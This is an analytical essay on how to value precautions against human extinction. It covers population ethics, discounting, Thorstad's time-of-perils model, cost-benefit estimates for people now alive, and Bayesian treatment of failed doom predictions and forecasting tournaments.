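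Parfit had a different objection. Suppose a government chooses a risky source of energy that causes a catastrophe several centuries later. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed if the government had chosen the safe source. As long as their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them. It still looks wrong, and a principle based only on whether anyone is worse off can't explain why.

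Parfit's side has a problem too. If only total happiness matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it and also explained what was wrong with the risky policy. Since both views have serious problems, it would be rash to base public policy entirely on 10¹⁶ future lives, or to give them no weight at all.

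Counting only living people can even reverse the conclusion of the asymmetry argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that such an AI, if it didn't kill everyone, would cure ageing and raise that to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises the life expectancy of living people when

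(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The cost of never building the AI, C in the threshold formula, now includes more than a thousand years of life for each person alive.

The 97% ceiling depends on people living for 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years, the ceiling would be 33%. The arithmetic also leaves out how deaths are distributed, so it would justify killing 97% of people to let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the best choice is often to wait a few years. He deliberately limits the paper to existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still finds this focus very uncharacteristic of a writer who did so much to draw attention to the far future.

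### Discounting the future

Economists usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit today. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies use discount rates between 2% and 7% a year. At 3%, the future is worth only about 33 years of benefits at the present level, however long it lasts. Extinction would then be hardly worse than the loss of one generation, and most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would count for almost nothing.

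The result holds only if there is a good reason for the discount. One reason is pure time preference, which treats a benefit as less important simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, one death today would be as bad as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, and few philosophers can see why the date of a death should matter that much. A better reason is uncertainty about whether future people will exist at all, since something else may kill everyone first. Discounting for this reason doesn't treat anyone's life as less important, and it leads to the most serious objection to Bostrom's numbers.

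### Why a dangerous future is worth less

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people matter as much as we do. He argues that saving humanity this century may still not have astronomical value, because humanity has to survive later centuries too. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6 and thinks preventing it is among the most important things people can do.

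Suppose every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The future is therefore worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 1/6, this comes to five centuries of human life. If r is 1/600, it comes to 599.

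Now suppose a precaution removes a share f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The precaution is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

and the risk r has cancelled out. With r at 1/6, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60, and survival is worth six centuries, so the precaution is worth a tenth of a century. With r at 1/600, it raises the chance of survival by only 1 in 6,000, but survival is worth 600 centuries, and the answer is again a tenth of a century.

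Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. In this model, prevention is not more valuable when extinction is more likely, though people who believe that extinction is likely often suppose that it is. A precaution that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth the same at any level of risk, while one that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.6 centuries when r is 1/600 but only 0.006 when r is 1/6.

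Even a tenth of a century is worth a billion lives if a century contains ten billion. At $1 million each, those lives would be worth 10,000 times the cost of a $100 billion precaution. Thorstad's argument weakens the case for precautions that reduce risk by much less. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a hundredth of a life, so he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. By contrast, if survival guaranteed Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, removing a trillionth of a 1-in-6 risk would be worth more than 1,600 lives.

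Surviving this century does not guarantee that humanity will last a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of extinction below about 1 in 540,000 in each century. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors in estimates of the value of preventing extinction leaves that value far below the leading estimates.

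Future centuries may also be better or more populous than this one. If their value rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of a 1-in-6 risk is worth 0.6 centuries at today's value. The same reduction is worth 6.6 centuries if value rises with the square of that number, and about 109 if it rises with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Even the largest of these values is tiny compared with Bostrom's figures.

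But if value grew exponentially, by at least 20% each century, the expected total would be infinite even with a 1-in-6 risk of extinction per century. Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. At about 2% a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Nor does having a million times as much money make a person a million times better off.

### The time of perils

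The value is still astronomical if the risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". Surviving it would be worth far more than surviving one dangerous century among many. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive through Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens on Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

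If the perils last N centuries and the risk then falls to s per century, the safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s to anyone who reaches it. A precaution that removes a share f of this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. With r at Ord's 1 in 6 and f at a tenth, the formula gives these values in centuries of human life:

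| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 13.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 138.9 | 32.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

So the period of peril has to be short and the later risk has to be tiny. Even the 0.01% per century in the bottom row would be hard to reach, since it is Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes. People would have to remove practically all the danger from their own technology. To last for most of Bostrom's billion years, they would also have to protect themselves against natural risks.

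Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and he expected greater wisdom to make it safe. Ord likewise hopes that humanity will grow out of a reckless adolescence. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would cut the risk so sharply. If countries cooperated fully, for example, each would count everyone's safety instead of only its own. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them this would raise the importance of prevention by a factor of twenty at most, while cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means dividing it by more than 1,600.

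Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society should spend a growing share of its income on safety. In his model, under certain conditions, this eventually drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the earth can push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but a country that pays for prevention gets only a fraction of the benefit.

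Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid, but a colony on Mars would help little against an engineered disease that travellers could carry there or a hostile AI that could follow them. Settling other star systems might give better protection because they are so far apart, but it would take many millennia. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the perils. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Someone who expects one this century therefore has a reason to believe the time of perils will be short, although the same person usually thinks that building it is the greatest peril.

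Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that the risk will fall. People who fear extinction because technology keeps getting more powerful need a reason to expect the trend to reverse. But the asymmetry argument doesn't depend on proof that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the case at the bottom left of the table and otherwise expects a constant risk of 1 in 6. The precaution is then worth about 14 centuries on average, rather than a tenth of one. So the model lowers the value of prevention by a large factor, but not all the way to fv unless the chance of lasting safety is tiny.

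### What governments should pay for people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid the dispute by leaving future generations out. They apply the method the US government already uses to decide whether a safer road or a cleaner power station is worth the money. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Relying mostly on Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, or about 17% combined. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

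They then cost a package of precautions at less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They assume that the package would cut the decade's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and calculate the benefit as follows:

- The package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
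- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The package is therefore worth more than it costs, even to a government that cares only about its present citizens. Several of these choices are cautious, and the calculation leaves out everyone in other countries. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

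The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. They support it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, but this only restates the assumption. On their cautious figures, the package's benefits to people now alive match its cost if it removes about 4% of the decade's risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove about 42%, which is much harder to believe.

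The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead, and at $100,000 a year Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of only $412 billion. If 80% of that goes to people now alive, their share is about $330 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that more principled estimates put a higher value on a year of life.

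Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the annual chance is about 1%. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the package costs.

Thorstad's model doesn't undermine this kind of argument. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for people now alive, and he gives Shulman and Thornley's work as an example.

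### Which arguments need future generations

The asymmetry argument works without counting future generations when a precaution is fairly cheap and the danger fairly likely, because the lives of the eight billion people alive now are enough to justify the precaution. But if only those lives count, a disaster that killed all but 10,000 people would be almost exactly as bad as extinction, even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Premise 1, that extinction is irreversible, therefore adds very little to this version of the argument.

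Whether future people count matters more when a government has to choose between dangers. Suppose it can cut either the chance of Parfit's 99% war by two percentage points or the chance of extinction by one. If only the living count, the first option saves an expected 158 million lives and the second 80 million. Someone who counts future people would probably choose the second, provided that survivors of the war could recover. Even with a constant 1-in-6 risk per century, extinction would mean losing about six centuries of human life.

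Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build a refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, because it would save almost none of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American paid $5 a year, the country could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming might spend far more, at the expense of pensions and medical care, and Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would keep it in office.

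The case for guarding against extinction depends most on future generations when the probability is very small. If the chance of extinction is 1 in a billion, a precaution that removes a tenth of it would save less than one living person on average. Spending $100 billion on that precaution makes sense only if the future is enormously valuable, which requires both a good chance of lasting safety and a moral view that counts people not yet born. If the people then alive are content, the same moral view is needed to count an existential disaster that kills nobody as a loss, such as the permanent halt to technological progress that Bostrom describes.

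Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence requires future generations, but not large ones. A world of ten million people would meet it as well as a world of ten billion. Similarly, for Parfit's believers in science and art, the best reason to prevent extinction is what people might still discover or make, however few there are.

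## Why failed predictions of doom should lower belief in the next one

The calculations so far have taken the probability of catastrophe as given. People who raise the track-record objection think the failure of past warnings should make that probability much lower.

### A century of failed predictions

Mueller begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. They were thinking partly of poison gas, which armies hardly used in the Second World War. Around the end of that war, the novelist H.G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. Instead, the Cold War ended with, in Mueller's words, "scarcely a shot being fired". He thinks people then became alarmed about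 the rise of Japan and China, then terrorism, and finally AI.

Other critics have drawn up similar lists. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, used one to oppose an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a think tank in Washington, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". These are the main dated examples:

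| Year | Who | Prediction | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Bertrand Russell | Odds of three to one against humanity surviving the century | Bailey |
| 1964 | *The New Republic*, a magazine | The world has entered an age of famine | CSIS |
| 1968 | Paul Ehrlich, biologist | Famine will kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s | Bailey |
| 1970 | S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution | 75% of living animal species will die out before 2000 | Bailey |
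| 1979 | Hans Morgenthau, political scientist | A nuclear world war is coming and nothing can prevent it | Mueller |
| 1982 | Jonathan Schell | People must soon choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons | Mueller |
| 2002 | Colin Campbell, petroleum geologist | Oil production will peak around 2022, possibly leading to human extinction | Bailey |

Some of these may have been real dangers that people averted rather than false alarms. But the list is striking because it includes eminent scholars. Russell was one of the leading logicians of his time, and he told *Playboy* that he was giving his odds "as a mathematician". Morgenthau was among the best-known scholars of international relations. They were clever, sincere and well informed, but they were wrong, so the same qualities in people who give warnings today are not enough to show that they are right.

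Bailey concludes that people are terrible at foresight, especially about apocalypses, and should learn about AI by trial and error. But poor foresight is also a reason to distrust predictions that a technology will be safe. It lowers the probability of doom only if people tend to overestimate danger. A list of failed warnings can't show that tendency, because it excludes false reassurances.

How much a failed prediction counts also depends on the probability it gave for disaster. If Russell's odds were right, humanity had a 25% chance of reaching 2000, compared with 99% if the true risk was only 1%. Survival was about four times as likely on the lower estimate, so it is fairly good evidence against Russell's odds.

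Forecasts of a 10% risk are much harder to refute. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone will be free to boast that they were "90 percent right". The problem is real, because surviving the decade would be 90% likely if they were right and almost certain if there was no danger, so survival would hardly distinguish between the two. Even if all such warnings were correct, it would take 29 independent ones before the chance of surviving them all fell below 5%. But for the same reason, a list of failed 10% warnings is much weaker evidence than a list of failed predictions of certain disaster like Morgenthau's.

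### Two base rates

Critics of extinction warnings take base rates from humanity's roughly 300,000 years of survival and from the record of failed warnings, but these are evidence about different things.

Suppose a town's river has not flooded in 300 years, and one resident has wrongly predicted a flood forty times. The 300 years without a flood are evidence that one is unlikely, and the forty failed predictions are evidence that the resident judges the risk poorly. If a company then builds a dam upstream, the 300 years become much weaker evidence, because nobody has observed the river with a dam on it. The resident's failures are still a reason to doubt him when he announces that the dam will burst, but they are very little reason to doubt an engineer who has inspected the dam and found a crack.

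New technologies are like the dam. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have always threatened people, but weak evidence about engineered diseases. Critics therefore have a stronger argument in the record of failed warnings, which includes many about new technology, though they must still show that the person giving the latest warning is more like the resident than the engineer.

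Both base rates for extinction must be zero, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Whether that makes them worthless as evidence is a separate dispute.

### What a hundred failures prove

The effect of a run of failures depends on what a person believed before looking at it, which statisticians call a prior. Let q be the share of extinction warnings that are true. Someone with no idea what q is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. For any particular q, the chance that N warnings in a row fail is (1 − q)ᴺ. Averaging over all the possible values gives

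∫₀¹ (1 − q)ᴺ dq = 1/(N + 1)

By the same formula, the chance that N + 1 warnings in a row fail is 1/(N + 2). Dividing this by 1/(N + 1) gives the chance that the next warning fails when N have already failed, which is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The chance that the next one is true is whatever remains:

1 − (N + 1)/(N + 2) = 1/(N + 2)

After 100 failed warnings, the probability that the next one is correct is 1 in 102, or about 1%. That is almost 80 times the 1-in-8,000 threshold for the $100 billion precaution that removes a tenth of the risk. It would take nearly 8,000 failed warnings to bring the probability down to that threshold.

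A critic can fairly object to the uniform prior because, with N = 0, the formula gives the first warning an implausibly high 50% chance of being true. The critic might think that warnings of extinction are never true, perhaps because people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable for anything to kill them all.

Suppose someone gives that view a credence of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all values of q, as before. If such warnings are never true, N failures are certain. Otherwise their chance is 1/(N + 1). The overall chance of N failures is therefore

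½ + ½ × 1/(N + 1) = (N + 2)/(2(N + 1))

The part of this that comes from the possibility that some warnings are true is 1/(2(N + 1)). Dividing that part by the total gives 1/(N + 2), so after N failures this person's credence that such warnings are ever true has fallen from one half to 1/(N + 2). Even if some are true, the chance that the next one is true is only 1/(N + 2), as in the earlier calculation. Multiplying the two gives

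1/(N + 2) × 1/(N + 2) = 1/(N + 2)²

After 100 failures this is 1 in 10,404, which is below the threshold of 1 in 8,000. Other starting credences give these results:

| Prior credence that such warnings are never true | Chance that the next is true after 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 102 |
| 1% | 1 in 206 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,247 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,404 |
| 90% | 1 in 92,820 |

Every row uses the same hundred failed predictions, yet the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 900. Two people could therefore agree about every past doom prediction and still disagree about whether to pay for the precaution. The probability falls below 1 in 8,000 for anyone whose prior credence in "never" was above about 43%. The disagreement is largely about whether there was already a good reason to think that nothing could kill everyone, and more failed predictions can't provide that reason.

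A critic doesn't need "never" to be exactly right. It is a strong claim, given that an asteroid impact helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. If the claim is instead that one such warning in a million is true, the result after 100 failures is about 1 in 10,300, almost the same as with "never".

The threshold also depends on the price of the precaution. If the precaution cost $1 billion and worked equally well, the threshold would be 1 in 800,000, and the next warning would meet it in every row of the table. If it cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1 in 80, and the warning would fall short in every row. The record by itself is therefore a strong reason to refuse very expensive precautions when nothing else supports the warning, but a weak reason to refuse cheap ones.

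Failed warnings are also hard to count, because several can concern the same hazard. Russell, Morgenthau and Schell all warned about nuclear war, so the absence of such a war doesn't count as three independent failures. If 100 warnings concerned only ten separate hazards, 10 would be a more reasonable value for N. The person who started with a credence of one half in "never" would then give the next warning a 1-in-144 chance of being right, well above the threshold.

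These formulas also assume that nothing distinguishes the next warning from the earlier ones. Anyone who has evidence about the particular hazard should use it. If that evidence is 100 times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, it raises a probability of 1 in 10,404 to about 1%.

### Would people predict doom anyway?

A debunking argument explains a belief by causes that would produce it whether or not it was true. Palladium suggests one for fears about technology, remarking that the demand for "techno-apocalypses" seems much greater than the supply. If people want stories about the end of the world and will tell them about any new technology, then hearing one tells us little about the technology.

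Palladium's history gives this argument some support. Popular fear that technology would destroy civilization began abruptly after the First World War. That war killed about the same share of the population as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars, but it changed how people saw the future much more. Palladium attributes part of the difference to many people's earlier belief that humanity was progressing beyond such wars. In *Man and Metals* (1932), a history of mining, T.A. Rickard warned that civilization might be destroyed by the forces it had created, but he named no particular weapon, so his warning seems to express a mood more than a forecast.

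*The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council, compares scenarios of AI disaster with religious prophecy. Both begin in disillusionment with the present world. A prophet then warns of a cataclysm and calls on people to prepare, a time of suffering follows, and in the end humanity's survival is at stake. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious of how well the story holds together. But a doctor who correctly warns a smoker about cigarettes also describes suffering to come and calls for a change of life.

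How much a warning should raise our belief in a danger depends on how often harmless technologies attract warnings. Suppose one technology in 10,000 could cause extinction, and that a dangerous one always attracts a warning. If 90% of harmless ones do too, a warning raises the probability that a technology is dangerous only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. If 1% of harmless ones do, it raises the probability to about 1%. The debunking argument is therefore strong only if harmless technologies often attract warnings.

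Palladium's own account suggests that people do not fear every new technology in this way. Neither the Industrial Revolution nor the trains, mass production and electric light that changed city life from the 1860s produced popular fear of apocalypse. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public paid almost no attention. The fear that arose after 1918 also had a sensible basis, since Palladium grants that people were right to expect ever more destructive weapons and that some foresaw the bombing of cities. Thirteen years after Rickard's book, the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Civilization did not end, but people had noticed a real change in what weapons could do.

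Debunking works best against secondhand belief. Someone who knows only that many people fear a technology should discount that fear if people would probably have felt it even if the technology were safe, but a virologist who has read the laboratory data doesn't need to rely on other people's fear. The argument also applies to reassurance, because investors have money at stake and almost everyone would rather not think about extinction, so people would often call a technology safe even if it weren't.

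### Why the most alarming estimates tend to be too high

Estimates of extinction risk can mislead even when the people who make them have no bias. When bidders at an auction can only guess what an oil field is worth, the winner has usually guessed too high. Similarly, when people compare many possible dangers and worry about the ones with the highest estimates, those estimates tend to be too high.

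Suppose ten hazards each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction. An analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. So the highest estimate will almost certainly be 1 in 1,000, ten times the true risk.

People can correct for this if they have some idea of what hazards are usually like and how large the errors are. Suppose that the typical hazard has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and about two thirds of hazards lie within a factor of ten of that. An analyst puts one particular hazard at 1 in 100. If both the true probabilities and the errors follow bell curves when measured in powers of ten, the corrected figures are roughly these:

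| Analyst's typical error | Best guess after correction | Average probability after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 370 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Factor of 100 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

The threshold formula should use the average probability, which is higher than the best guess because the true probability could still be far above that guess. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the hazard still passes the 1-in-8,000 threshold even though the best guess does not. The hazard fails if the typical error is a factor of 100.

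This correction can reverse the order of two dangers. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 that is usually right to within a factor of three falls to an average of about 1 in 2,300. That is still higher than the corrected figure for the speculative hazard in the bottom row, whose original estimate was ten times higher. People who study well-measured risks such as asteroids therefore have some reason to complain when much vaguer dangers rank far above theirs on a list.

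But the correction, like the calculations about failed warnings, depends on a prior. Nobody has measured the typical chance that a hazard will cause extinction, and someone who starts from 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million will end up much more worried. The same selection also removes some dangerous hazards from the list because their estimates are too low, and nobody is likely to go back and check them.

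### When forecasters and experts argued about extinction

If failed predictions should make people sceptical, forecasters with good records might be expected to give low estimates of extinction risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared such forecasters with experts. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier contests to predict events up to two years away. The others were experts from universities, laboratories and think tanks.

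In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already explained why ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and near-term events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. Organisers also can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to give or receive the prize. So the institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and correct guesses about what other participants would predict.

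The tournament ran from June to October and covered 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

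Scott Alexander explains the definitions in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results, and readers discussing it supply the figures for nuclear war. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

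| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters were much less worried, but their estimates don't refute the asymmetry argument. They put the risk from AI at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is about thirty times the threshold of 1 in 8,000. Their estimate for nuclear war, about 1 in 1,350, is also above the threshold. Of the hazards that readers discussed, only engineered diseases fell below it, and only slightly, at 1 in 10,000. Precautions against those diseases would also prevent smaller epidemics. A government could accept the superforecasters' estimates and still pay for the precaution against AI, as long as it removed a tenth of the risk.

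Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought because the prospect of being embarrassed by the outcome was remote. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

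Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for diseases and nuclear weapons. This could be a sign that temperament drives the estimates, which would support debunking them. But it could also come from a considered view that civilization is fragile, since a fragile civilization would be in more danger from all three.

Some of the sceptics used the track-record objection. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that many others suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted. McCluskey thought that answering 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI might surpass humans. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial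 machine learning expertise, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

The two groups were not neutral samples either. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying one. The organisers had apparently counted one participant as a superforecaster, but he said that he wasn't one and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

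In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone used to percentages may think of 1% as a very low answer, although it means odds of 1 in 100. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. Even a thousandth of the effect on the public would be larger than any of the errors in the table of corrected estimates.

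The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

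Although they were too cautious about some technology, both groups expected too much from green technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts predicted 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

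Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For the same reason, Alexander's rock had an excellent record until the volcano erupted.

The surprise about AI weakens one reason for the superforecasters' low estimate, but perhaps not by much. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI with human-level general abilities would exist by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Many of them evidently doubted that even such an AI would kill nearly everyone.

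Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the tournament's results. He felt he ought to defer to so many capable people, but he found the sceptics' arguments poor and lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. The institute's later analysis gives him no clear reason to move further, because it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

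## What the record of warnings contains and how to score it

One of the most exact doomsday predictions ever published fell due on Friday, November 13, 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students calculated in *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on that day. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the paper, according to MacEachern (2026) in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*.

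Von Foerster and his students fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the population over the previous 2,000 years. On their curve, the population roughly doubled each time the years left before late 2026 halved. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the curve matched the population well until about 1993. For 2010 it gave about 11 billion people, but the actual figure was 7 billion.

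It is hard to say what kind of prediction the paper made, though it would fit easily into a list of failed ones. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen considers the exact day a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and the formula had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster's paper also explained that halving the birth rate would avoid the disaster. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

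An infinite population was never possible, so that part of the warning was a false alarm whatever people did. The milder warning that people would become dangerously crowded is harder to judge because the birth rate fell.

### What people actually predicted

Lists of failed predictions usually mix several kinds of claim, and different evidence counts against each.

| Kind of claim | Examples | What counts against it |
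|---|---|---|
| Certain doom by a date | Von Foerster's paper, taken literally | The date passes |
| Certain doom with no date | Wells on the end of life, Morgenthau on nuclear war | A long wait |
| Mass death short of extinction | *The New Republic* and Ehrlich on famine | Far fewer people die |
| A stated probability | Russell's odds of three to one, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% | Many similar forecasts fail |
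| Doom unless people act | Schell on nuclear weapons | People don't act and are still safe |

Claims that humans will certainly go extinct by a given date are rarer than critics suggest. None of the seven dated predictions from Bailey, CSIS and Mueller in the earlier table makes that claim. Russell gave odds, Campbell wrote only that extinction was possible, and Ripley predicted the loss of animal species. The clearest examples are religious, such as the American broadcaster Harold Camping's announcement that the world would end on October 21, 2011.

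Predictions of mass death are often precise enough to be proved clearly wrong. CSIS cites writers of the early 1970s who thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now has more than eight billion. This is good evidence that those writers misjudged farming but weak evidence about extinction, since mass death does happen. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and AIDS has killed more than 40 million.

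Some entries combine a real danger with an extreme forecast about it. Palladium lists fears that pollution would leave the world a barren wasteland and that global warming would make it too hot for human life. Neither has happened, but air pollution still kills millions of people a year, so someone who counts "pollution" as a failed warning has to specify which prediction failed.

Conditional warnings are the hardest to score. Schell wrote in 1982 that people would soon have to choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons. In the 44 years since, they have done neither, which counts against him. But governments acted on part of his advice, cutting the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint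 is the reason there has been no nuclear war, some of the warnings on his list were not false alarms, because people rarely decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

### The ozone layer and the year-2000 bug

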